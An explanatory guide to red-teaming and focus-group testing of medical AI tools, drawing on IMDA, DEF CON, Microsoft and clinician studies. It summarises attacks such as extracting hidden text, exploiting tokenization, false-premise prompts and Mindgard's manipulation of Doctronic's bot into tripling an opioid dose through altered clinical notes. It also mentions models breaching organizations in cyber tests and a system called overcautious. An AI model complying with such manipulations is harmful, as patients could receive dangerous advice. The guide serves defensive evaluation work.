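A hospital that wants to test a tool for drafting replies to patients must first decide what the testers may do, and to which systems. The testers need written permission from the hospital, and usually from the software vendor and the model's provider, because the attacks also reach those companies' computers. In January 2026 IMDA, a Singapore government agency, invited more than 80 people from 14 countries to make simulated AI applications leak hidden text. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), the rules limited the use of AI tools and forbade testers to overload the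 system, use brute force or share answers. A hospital's testers should work in a copy of the tool with invented patients and no connection to outside systems, because a poorly contained test can affect other organizations. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the models reached real companies through misconfigured evaluations.

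Testers should choose what to test by starting from the possible harms. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report that Microsoft's red team first asks how people could be harmed, then works backwards to how that might happen. For the hospital, a draft might delay emergency care, promise a drug or reveal another patient's details. The team also tests the whole product, not just the model. In one video-processing product, the weakness was an outdated component unrelated to the LLM. The product's developers updated the component and cut it off from the network.

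Testers need to know the subject as well as the technology, and ideally the patients' languages. IMDA's testers tried the same seven challenges in English and in a language of their own country. One type of attack, which exploits how a model breaks text into pieces, succeeded in 22% of attempts in English and 53% in the other languages. Three of the four types of attack succeeded more often in the other languages, though one of them by only a percentage point. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a Microsoft model's safety training in English carried over well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. But IMDA's languages included Khmer, Lao and Burmese, which have much less text to train on, and Microsoft's team acknowledges that such languages need further study.

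The hospital should define failure before anyone starts. IMDA's definition left no room for argument, because it depended only on whether a tester submitted the hidden text. Judging a medical answer is harder. In its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, requires two of three judges to agree that an attempt succeeded. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* who gets to define problematic behaviour. If the vendor alone decides, it may count invented facts as failures but ignore missing warnings, which patients would care about just as much.

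For each attempt, someone should record the full conversation, the model version, the patient data supplied and the number of tries. IMDA saw identical prompts produce data leaks only some of the time, so a single saved output is a poor guide to a fault's severity. A severity rating should also consider who could trigger the failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user produces it by accident than when an attacker deliberately elicits it. The hospital shouldn't lower the rating just because a clinician will read the draft, unless it has measured how many such faults its clinicians catch.

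Microsoft's red team only finds problems, and the product teams repair them. Several rounds of testing and repair work better than one, because a repair can create a new weakness. Retesting also takes more tries than people tend to expect. If a prompt caused a failure 10% of the time, one clean retry is very little evidence that the repair worked, because the unrepaired tool would pass nine times out of ten. It takes 29 clean retries to bring the chance that an unrepaired tool would pass them all below 5%. The people who built the tool usually want to launch it, so the hospital should name someone outside the project who can delay release, and decide beforehand which severity ratings will delay it.

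### How testers work

For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 people who provoke LLM failures. They held the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, and asked participants to demonstrate their work on screen. The group included security testers, researchers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models out of curiosity or for fun, and many also worried about what the technology might do.

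Inie and colleagues sorted their participants' methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, but a newcomer could learn all of them and still be a poor tester. Participants typically tried something, looked at the output and chose the next step by intuition. One of them objected to calling the techniques a toolbox, because people know what a tool does, and preferred a "pile of powders and potions". A saved prompt shows what finally worked, but not why the tester thought of it or which ideas they dropped along the way.

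Most participants also kept poor records, scattered over notes and documents, and many thought they should do better. Even good records go out of date, because providers keep changing their models and a prompt that works now may stop working. Testing also has no clear end point. Testers stop when the output seems good enough for their purpose, so the hospital learns little about what they might have found with another hour. The hospital would learn more by recording testers' screens and having them explain their choices as they work than by collecting successful prompts.

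The study is a better guide to how people think while testing than to how professional teams operate, since such teams barely existed at the time. Inie and colleagues started with the most active people in public discussions and asked them to recommend others. They chose to study people who write prompts by hand, which is partly why they describe red teaming as a manual activity. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a newer study based on 22 interviews, explains that company exercises are often confidential, so researchers can seldom watch them and have to rely on what testers say afterwards.

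### The public event at DEF CON

The largest early exercise took place in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists eight developers whose models participants could attack, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, set out 21 challenges, such as making a model reveal a hidden credit card number, get a calculation wrong or invent a US law.

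Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations. They submitted 6,384 that they believed had succeeded, and the graders accepted 2,702. The slides print an acceptance rate of 45.39%, but 2,702 out of 6,384 is 42.3%. Accepted submissions made up 15.5% of all conversations. ITPro Today mistakenly reports 2,702 as the total number of submissions, which makes the later percentages harder to interpret.

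Neither overall rate means much, because both depend on which challenges people chose. The credit card challenge drew 2,350 conversations, and the one about overcorrecting for minority groups drew 191. ITPro Today reports that graders accepted 76% of submissions for faulty mathematics but only 20% for excusing human rights violations. The results can't be used to rank the companies' models either. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the organisers' summary, which says the data carried no vendor labels. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, and others had supplied systems with additional safeguards.

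The most useful finding for a hospital is that the chatbots readily accepted false premises. When a contestant asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it is not, the chatbot's answer mentioned the country's large reserves of high-quality ore. Patients can give a chatbot a false premise by accident, for example by writing that their doctor stopped a drug when the doctor only reduced the dose. The organisers also warned that innocent users may lead a model towards the answer they want to hear.

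### Clinicians test medical answers

For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) gathered 80 clinicians, students and technical specialists in mixed groups. Participants wrote difficult prompts that a clinician might use, and the organisers told them to avoid openly hostile instructions. The researchers ran 376 prompts once on each of four versions of ChatGPT, which produced 1,504 responses.

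Two medically trained students judged every response, and a third settled disagreements. A response failed if it could harm a patient, disclosed identifying information inappropriately, contained an inaccuracy or misleading vagueness, or perpetuated bias. In total, 303 responses (20.1%) failed. Of these, 156 had problems with accuracy, 101 with bias, 71 with safety and 31 with privacy, and some had more than one kind of problem. The 71 safety failures were 4.7% of all responses, which is a more relevant figure for readers mainly worried about injury.

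In one privacy failure, GPT-4 wrote a letter telling a patient that he had brain cancer, even though the user said they would leave it in the lobby of the patient's workplace. When asked directly, the models said it was not appropriate to leave health information in a public place. A reviewer who saw only the letter might find it accurate and kind, because the problem was where the user planned to leave it.

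GPT-3.5 failed on 97 prompts, GPT-4 on 62, GPT-4 with internet access on 67 and the later GPT-4o on 77. Of the 97 prompts that GPT-3.5 failed, 85 got a proper answer from at least one newer version, but 81 of the 279 that it handled properly failed with at least one. A hospital that changes models should therefore rerun every test, including those the old model passed. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since each version answered each prompt only once. But 12 prompts failed in all four versions, when fewer than one would be expected if failures were independent, so those 12 deserve attention first.

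### What Microsoft's account adds

By October 2024, Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. The paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues is evidence of how a company works and what kinds of failure it finds. It does not show how common those failures are, because it does not report how many attempts the team made or how many failed. It is also the team's own account, and the team chose the five cases it describes.

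In one case, testers held long conversations with a chatbot while playing someone who had lost a relative, wanted mental health advice or intended self-harm. Deciding whether a reply was acceptable took expertise they didn't have, so they are developing guidelines with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine. The work also exposes testers to disturbing material, so the team recommends letting them step away and supporting their mental health.

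| Exercise | Testers | Attempts | Failures | Definition of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 17,469 conversations, 6,384 submitted | 2,702 accepted | Graders agree that the tester met the challenge |
| Chang and colleagues | 80 | 376 prompts, 1,504 responses | 303 | Unsafe, inaccurate, biased or a breach of privacy |
| Microsoft | Company team and outside experts | Over 80 operations | No count | Harm or security breach, depending on the product |

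Public exercises are easier to study than company ones, but they may not be typical. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) compares six exercises, most of them by companies, and notes that industry teams do not disclose all their methods. A company that published only its best-organised exercise would make its other exercises seem better than they were.

### Why a success rate is not a failure rate

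The 20.1% in the medical exercise comes from prompts that people wrote to expose weaknesses. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, describes it as the share of responses "in medical contexts" with inappropriate content, which a reader could easily take for the error rate in a clinic. The two rates can differ enormously for the same tool. If a share d of messages are difficult, and the tool fails on a share p of those and a share q of the rest, the overall failure rate is

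dp + (1 − d)q.

Suppose the tool fails on 20% of difficult messages and 0.5% of simple ones. Testers who write only difficult messages will see a failure rate of 20%. If 1% of real messages are difficult, the failure rate in service is about 0.7%. Estimating that rate requires a random sample of real messages, which a sampling audit provides.

For deliberate attacks, a success rate per attempt can understate the danger, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 22%, the lowest rate IMDA measured in English, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 92%. Real attempts aren't independent, since someone who has misunderstood a system may keep failing in the same way. Only six of IMDA's testers solved all seven challenges in both languages. Still, a hospital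 has good reason to limit how often one account can try and to review accounts that keep trying.

Red teams can also easily overrate a search that finds nothing. At DEF CON, one well-known trick failed in all 580 attempts, which by the rule of three implies a success rate below about 0.5% for similar attempts on those models. But the same chatbots readily accepted false premises, so a team that had tested only the trick would have wrongly declared them safe. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research suggesting that for any output an LLM has a non-zero chance of producing, some prompt can elicit it. They therefore aim to make attacks more expensive rather than impossible.

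The hospital can still find out how thorough its testers were. It could plant known weaknesses in the test copy and count how many the testers find, as with seeded errors in a review queue. Or two teams could search separately. If one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and five are the same, the second team found a quarter of the first team's faults. If it also found a quarter of all the faults, there are about 60, of which about 30 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy faults.

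### People and automated tests

Microsoft's team built a tool, PyRIT, that generates variations of a prompt, runs known attacks and scores the outputs. Automation is better for repetitive work, such as the dozens of retries needed to check a fix. It can also cover many more topics, languages and wordings than a small team could by hand.

People are better placed than software to notice kinds of failure that nobody has listed. Bullwinkel and colleagues rely on people to set priorities, combine weaknesses in different parts of a product and define new harms. They also report that models score simple matters such as hate speech well but are less reliable in medicine, where an expert has to judge. This limits automation in hospitals. If software produces 10,000 test drafts and two clinicians each spend two minutes on every draft, the review takes 667 hours of clinicians' time. Software can select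 suspicious drafts for them to review, but it may discard failures it can't detect.

This division of labour is the team's view from experience. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not compare people and software under equal conditions, and their account dates from January 2025. Since PyRIT uses LLMs to write attacks, better models should make it more inventive. A fair comparison would give both sides the same budget and the same system. Judges who don't know whether a person or the software found each failure would then count the distinct failures, so that variations of one weakness count only once.

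### Bounties and reports after release

After release, a company can run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report faults under set rules. In ordinary software, a fault usually recurs when someone repeats the steps, so the company can confirm a report quickly. A fault in an LLM can be harder to confirm because the model may answer properly the second time, and people may disagree about whether the first answer was wrong.

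*To Err is AI* (2024) describes how adjudicators at DEF CON's 2024 event judged each report on whether the flaw mattered, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. They found it crucial to separate systematic flaws from single failures. Suppose the documentation gives an error rate of 5% for questions about doses. One wrong dose is consistent with that rate, but 20 wrong answers to 100 varied questions chosen before anyone saw the results would show that the documentation is wrong.

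The rewards reflected the same distinction. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* announced $500 for showing that the documentation needed changing and $50 for one valid prompt that violated it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a winner's account that also describes the aim as finding major flaws instead of one-off tricks. The smaller reward is still useful because one odd failure may be the first sign of a pattern.

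Judging the 6,384 submissions from the 2023 event would take 532 hours at five minutes each, and graders rejected more than half of them. For a later contest with $171,800 in prizes, Gray Swan used automated judging, and the UK's AI Security Institute reviewed appeals by hand. Appeals can correct wrongly rejected reports but not wrongly accepted ones. The number of valid reports therefore depends on how accurate the judging is. It also rises with the size of the reward and the number of people looking, so a provider that reports more faults than its rival may just have a better programme for finding them.

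Providers can limit the risk by giving outsiders a separate version to attack. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a challenge to test a new set of filters on a demo version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A separate version keeps attacks away from customers, but it also leaves out whatever customers have added, so a hospital can't assume that a provider's bounty has tested the hospital's prompts or its link to patient records.

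Researchers who test a live service without an invitation may lose their accounts, since filters for dangerous requests can't distinguish testers from people with bad intentions. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow stated rules. *Position: A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) calls for such commitments, arguing that such influential systems need independent evaluation and that leading companies give outsiders little access. Bad actors might claim to be researchers, but rules that require prompt private reporting and forbid access to other people's data would make that claim harder to sustain. Staff would still have to judge doubtful cases.

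A report to one company may not reach others with the same problem. If a hospital finds that a model leaves out urgent warnings, every hospital that uses the model needs to know. Inie and colleagues mention that the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance keeps a public database of AI vulnerabilities and incidents. Chang and colleagues published their prompts so that others can reuse them. Public tests become less useful over time because developers can train a model to pass them without fixing the weakness, so a hospital should keep some of its own tests private.

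### Outside tests of Doctronic

The case of Doctronic, the company behind Utah's prescription-renewal pilot, shows how hard it can be to settle what an outside test means. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that the security firm Mindgard got the company's system to spread vaccine conspiracy theories, recommend methamphetamine as a treatment and triple a patient's dose of the opioid OxyContin. Mindgard alerted the company in January, and the researchers say the flaws were still there in March.

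SC Media adds that most of the manipulations lasted only for one session. More seriously, researchers could make lasting changes through clinical notes, so an altered prescription could go to a human clinician for approval. Doctronic and the Utah programme replied that the pilot can't renew controlled substances and has additional safeguards. That is a good answer to the OxyContin example, but it doesn't settle whether someone could alter the dose of a drug that the pilot does renew.

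It is also unclear how closely the tested system matched the one in the pilot. Axios describes it as the AI behind the refill bot, while MedCity News (2026) describes it only as a chatbot made by the same company. When the state's medical board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. That physician would probably notice a tripled dose if the previous prescription was on the screen, but might not if the altered note was the only source.

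By July, Utah had removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats, from the list in response to safety concerns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The only publication about Doctronic's technology was a paper by the company's own scientists that had not been independently reviewed, though the company planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in the year. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, said the system had so far been overly cautious and often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors. His remark is about ordinary requests, and a system that is overcautious with those can still accept a falsified note.

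## Focus groups before and after release

If a tester gets a chatbot to triple a dose, any clinician would call the answer wrong, but other failures depend on who reads the answer. In a focus group, people who would use the system can explain what they took an answer to mean, whether it offended them and what they would have done next. A hacker or an output reviewer may miss all of this because they see only the text.

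Some answers that fail in this way are accurate. *An Evidence-Based AI Virtual Assistant for Young People* (Bryant, Hallett and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for people with ADHD that draws on guidance from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). One tester called some of its advice "misleading in terms of real world experience". Another could already look up the official guidance and wanted to know how to get round the obstacles in practice. People who helped with the design also raised concerns about wording that a fact-checker would have accepted. They asked for plain explanations of terms such as "titration", which a patient could misunderstand, and wanted the chatbot to avoid the word "deficit" outside clinical definitions.

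People can also trust an answer for the wrong reason. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that in the first test of GOV.UK Chat, in late 2023, some users dismissed the risk of inaccurate answers because they trusted the GOV.UK name. This trust affects how much harm a wrong answer does, but comparing answers with official guidance would not reveal it.

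Group discussion may also explain why people use a system. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) covers workshops on menstrual health in which participants talked about My AI, the chatbot built into Snapchat. One had asked it about a headache, and it told her to "sleep again". Another had used it because her phone's data package covered only social media, so a link to a medical website would probably have been of little use to her.

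### Recruiting people and showing them the system

A hospital that wants patients' views on its AI-drafted replies can most easily recruit people it already knows, but they may be unusually interested or well educated. In *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Foresman, Biro and colleagues (2025) recruited 17 participants through email, word of mouth, a patient advisory council and a university network. Eleven had a postgraduate or professional degree. *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (2026) describes workshops on Mia, a mental health chatbot, in which some participants came from the same team's earlier projects. To hear from others, the hospital could invite a random sample of patients who have sent messages, pay them for their time and separately approach patients who avoid the portal.

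Patients may not want to contradict a doctor in the same focus group. *Large Language Models as Information Sources* (2025) used six online groups and separated health professionals from people with personal experience of the health problems discussed. This let those people talk with others who had similar experiences.

Participants can react to a description, a demonstration or a system they have used themselves. Foresman and colleagues read out each scenario in about a minute. Descriptions can be used before a system exists, but participants have to imagine how good the answers would be. In the six online groups, moderators entered health questions adapted from social media posts into ChatGPT and Google's AI Overview, and participants suggested further questions and thought aloud about the answers. Having participants use a system themselves takes longer but can reveal problems that appear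 only with repeated use. For *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), six university students used ChatLab, a tool for building one's own supportive chatbot, every day for a week before a two-hour discussion.

### From the discussion to a list of changes

Focus groups are small and their sessions are short. In *Building a Natural Language Processing Augmented Information Support System*, about a tool for prostate cancer patients and their families, groups had three to ten people and sessions lasted 45 to 75 minutes. The order of activities matters. In the workshops in *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026), participants listed the chatbot behaviour they wanted before the facilitators showed them a list of problematic behaviour. The reverse order would have made it hard to tell which worries were the participants' own. Moderators learn more by asking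 what participants would do after reading a reply than by asking whether they like it.

Researchers then usually code the transcript by attaching a short label to each relevant remark and grouping the labels into themes. Two members of Foresman's team coded independently and settled their disagreements, and a patient-led committee reviewed the themes. Bryant and colleagues instead sorted remarks under headings they had chosen in advance, such as the avatar, the speech and the content. Developers can use such headings easily, but a remark on an unexpected topic may not fit any of them.

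Formal coding of focus group feedback can come too late to shape the product. *MyLungHealth, a Patient-Facing Education Tool for Lung Cancer Screening* describes a team that discussed the feedback after each group and considered whether a change was feasible, appropriate and worth the effort. The team made the obvious changes before the next group met, and completed the formal coding only after the last one. The tool apparently does not use an LLM, but the procedure would suit one that does. A hospital that works this way should keep a register of complaints that records the decision on each, the reason and the person responsible, so that awkward remarks are not lost between the discussion and the next version.

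### What patients and clinicians have said

Foresman and colleagues asked their 17 patients and relatives to discuss five uses of AI and rate their comfort with each from 1 to 5. An AI scribe that takes notes during a visit averaged 4.24. A portal chatbot that reviews the patient's records and offers opinions averaged 3.68. A virtual human that announces a diabetes diagnosis by video, with no physician present, averaged 1.68.

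With so few participants, only the virtual human's low score stands out clearly, and the reason for it is uncertain because the scenario had both an artificial face and no doctor. Participants also brought up reliability, disclosure and data security, and one wanted to read the scribe's note before it entered the chart. The session was meant to produce recommendations, so there was no existing product to fix.

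Mentioning AI can change people's reactions. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 people for *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*. Respondents slightly preferred AI-written replies, by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, but they were less satisfied when told that AI wrote a reply than when told that a human did. A focus group that learns at the start that AI wrote a reply may therefore spend its time discussing AI in general. The moderator could show unlabelled replies first and reveal who wrote them later.

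Clinicians' views on drafts tend to come from pilot teams, surveys and interviews rather than focus groups. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest case to a focus group, a pilot at Ohio State University in which a team with six primary care physicians revised the prompts over several rounds. Such a team can change the tool quickly, but its members come to know it so well that they may overlook what would puzzle a newcomer. The team should also include nurses, because *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) found that nurses and physicians in its pilot judged the same drafting tool differently.

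*Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* reports that physicians who used an AI scribe noticed improvements in its notes, which had become more formal, repeated fewer diagnoses and separated the patient's problems better. These changes came after the pilot but before the interviews, so the interviews cannot have prompted them. Complaints during the pilot might have, or the developer might have found the faults itself.

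### Two systems in the hands of users

The ADHD project gathered requests in workshops with nine people who had ADHD or experience of supporting someone with it, and with three health professionals. The team then built a prototype on GPT-4o. Three young people with ADHD and three parents tried it in one-to-one sessions, thinking aloud while using it.

The workshops changed the specification more than they changed the prototype. Participants had wanted trustworthy sources, and the developers gave the model official health guidance, but testers could not find out where a particular answer came from. Participants had also asked in nearly every workshop for more choice, including over the avatar's appearance. The software platform limited the options, and the team settled on a woman in medical scrubs. Some testers thought she looked professional, while others found her clinical or unsettling.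 Testers again asked for a choice or a way to turn her off.

The chatbot also restarted during some sessions and erased the conversation. Bryant and colleagues turned the feedback into seven recommendations for later development, so it is too early to know whether the problems will go away. The interviewer already knew all the testers, who may have been more polite than strangers would be.

GOV.UK Chat has a longer record of testing and revision. *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports that nearly 70% of users in the first test found its answers useful, but the answers were not accurate enough for a government website. Users' approval was evidently a poor measure of accuracy. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports that, in later designs, putting text in boxes drew users' attention to the answers, and users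 said that yellow made the assistant feel friendlier. The team also addressed hallucination under the heading "Check this answer". These aims may conflict, since a friendlier assistant could encourage the misplaced trust seen in the first test.

Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that systematically reading conversation logs was central to finding problems and guiding changes. The project is therefore good evidence that testing with users can improve a public-service chatbot, but it doesn't show that group discussion alone would have improved this one.

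### The chance that a small group meets a problem

If a share p of users would encounter a problem, the chance that at least one of n independent participants encounters it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula used for an attacker's repeated attempts.

| Share of users who would meet the problem | 6 participants | 24 participants | 100 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74% | 99.5% | Almost 100% |
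| 5% | 26% | 71% | 99% |
| 1% | 6% | 21% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 2% | 10% |

In four groups of six, someone will probably encounter a problem that affects one user in twenty, but almost certainly no one will encounter one that affects one in a thousand. Participants must also notice the problem and mention it. If half of those who encounter the 5% problem notice it, and half of those who notice mention it, the chance of hearing about it from 24 people drops from 71% to 26%, about the same as with six people who always notice and mention problems. The hospital would need about 98 participants to bring the chance back to 71%.

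The faults people notice depend on what they know. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025), young people used their existing knowledge of facts and current trends to find faults in AI systems. A patient could recognise a dismissive tone, but would be unlikely to notice that a reply about leg pain had left out the possibility of a blood clot.

The formula also holds only if each participant uses the system separately, but in a demonstration everyone sees the same answers. If the moderator shows five answers, a fault that occurs in 5% of answers has a 23% chance of appearing, no matter how many people are watching. Letting participants enter their own questions on their own devices is therefore worth the extra effort.

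Finding rare problems takes far more people than a focus group includes. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions in two pilots. A problem that affects one user in a thousand would have affected about ten of them. Staff can see from the logs what the system answered, but seldom what the users understood, so they could take puzzling examples to a focus group.

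### Confident speakers, sponsors and polite answers

One confident person can do most of the talking in a focus group of six. Researchers can measure how evenly people talk with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone says the same amount. If one of four people produces 60% of the words and the others share the rest equally, the coefficient is 0.35. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an average of about 0.19 in an experiment with 138 groups, and finds that an LLM facilitator did not make participation more even. These groups were already fairly balanced, so there was little imbalance to correct.

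Even when everyone gets equal time to talk, participants may agree with whoever speaks first. Having them write down their views before the discussion helps prevent this. It also lets the moderator raise a point that only one person wrote down, without naming that person. In the 90-minute sessions in *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption* (2024), groups of three wrote down possible harms individually before discussing them, while groups of four worked in smaller groups first.

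The sponsor can influence both what people say and how their comments are used. Patients may hesitate to criticise a tool in front of the hospital that treats them. An outside moderator and a promise of anonymity should help, but the hospital still decides which complaints to act on. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) describes a survey of 429 chatbot users for a project to evaluate LLMs for Dutch government. When the users' priorities differed from those already set, the researchers suggested that users might not be aware of the broader risks. They did not investigate the cause, and used the survey mostly to confirm that nothing crucial was missing. They may have been right about the users, and they recommended giving users' needs more weight in future. But consultation can't change much if the organisers are free to explain away any disagreement. As with ethical hacking, a hospital should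 decide beforehand which findings would delay release. It should also publish its reasons for rejecting suggestions.

What people say about a tool may also differ from how they use it. In the pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, many clinicians felt that AI drafts reduced their burden, yet most drafts went unused. People may misjudge their own knowledge too. Most teenagers interviewed for *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) thought they understood AI fairly well, but the researchers found their understanding superficial.

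Researchers usually reduce the reliance on memory by collecting records during use, such as diaries and chat logs. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) studied American adults who were already using LLMs at least weekly for emotional support. It combined interviews with 18 people, four-week diaries from eight, optional chat logs and two focus groups with seven participants in all. Logs show what the chatbot wrote, and focus groups let people compare their interpretations. Someone who remembers a reply as supportive may describe it differently after another participant calls a similar reply manipulative.

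### Do the products change?

Few published studies trace a focus group comment to a specific change, and fewer test whether the change worked. ChatLab is the clearest example. After six students discussed the tool, the researchers added a field for extra description, let users edit the whole prompt, shortened hints that might steer users' choices, and added a conversation history and an FAQ page. They also read the students' conversation logs and found no harmful output. This is weak reassurance for an emotional support tool because, by the rule of three, 42 harmless daily sessions would still be compatible with harm in about 7% of sessions.

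Other documented changes are similarly easy to make. *Evaluating a large language model-powered system for semi-structured interview in health research* reports that early feedback led to larger type, higher contrast and speech input. *A Culturally Tailored Artificial Intelligence Chatbot (K-Bot) to Promote Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* describes clearer button labels and a help section, added after users had trouble navigating. The research team tested these updates itself, so it could confirm that the buttons worked but not that users found navigation easier.

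Researchers who convene groups after release can draw on real experience but often have no power over the product. The researchers who heard about My AI's advice on headaches, for example, could not change Snapchat. *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (2025) proposed design considerations based on interviews with 16 officials, community leaders and residents about Atlanta's city-services chatbot, but it was up to the city to adopt them. A deployer that runs its own groups can change its prompts, sources and screens immediately, though it usually has to ask the provider to change the model.

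Some requests are too large for the next version. Explaining how ADHD services work in practice, for instance, would require sources beyond the official guidance and someone to keep them accurate. An organisation can avoid losing such a request by turning it into a test. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, community members acted as researchers and said what they would value most in a conversation about health. Two of the resulting criteria were conciseness and whether a consultation lasted about as long as participants expected. Developers can apply criteria like these to every later version without reconvening the group.
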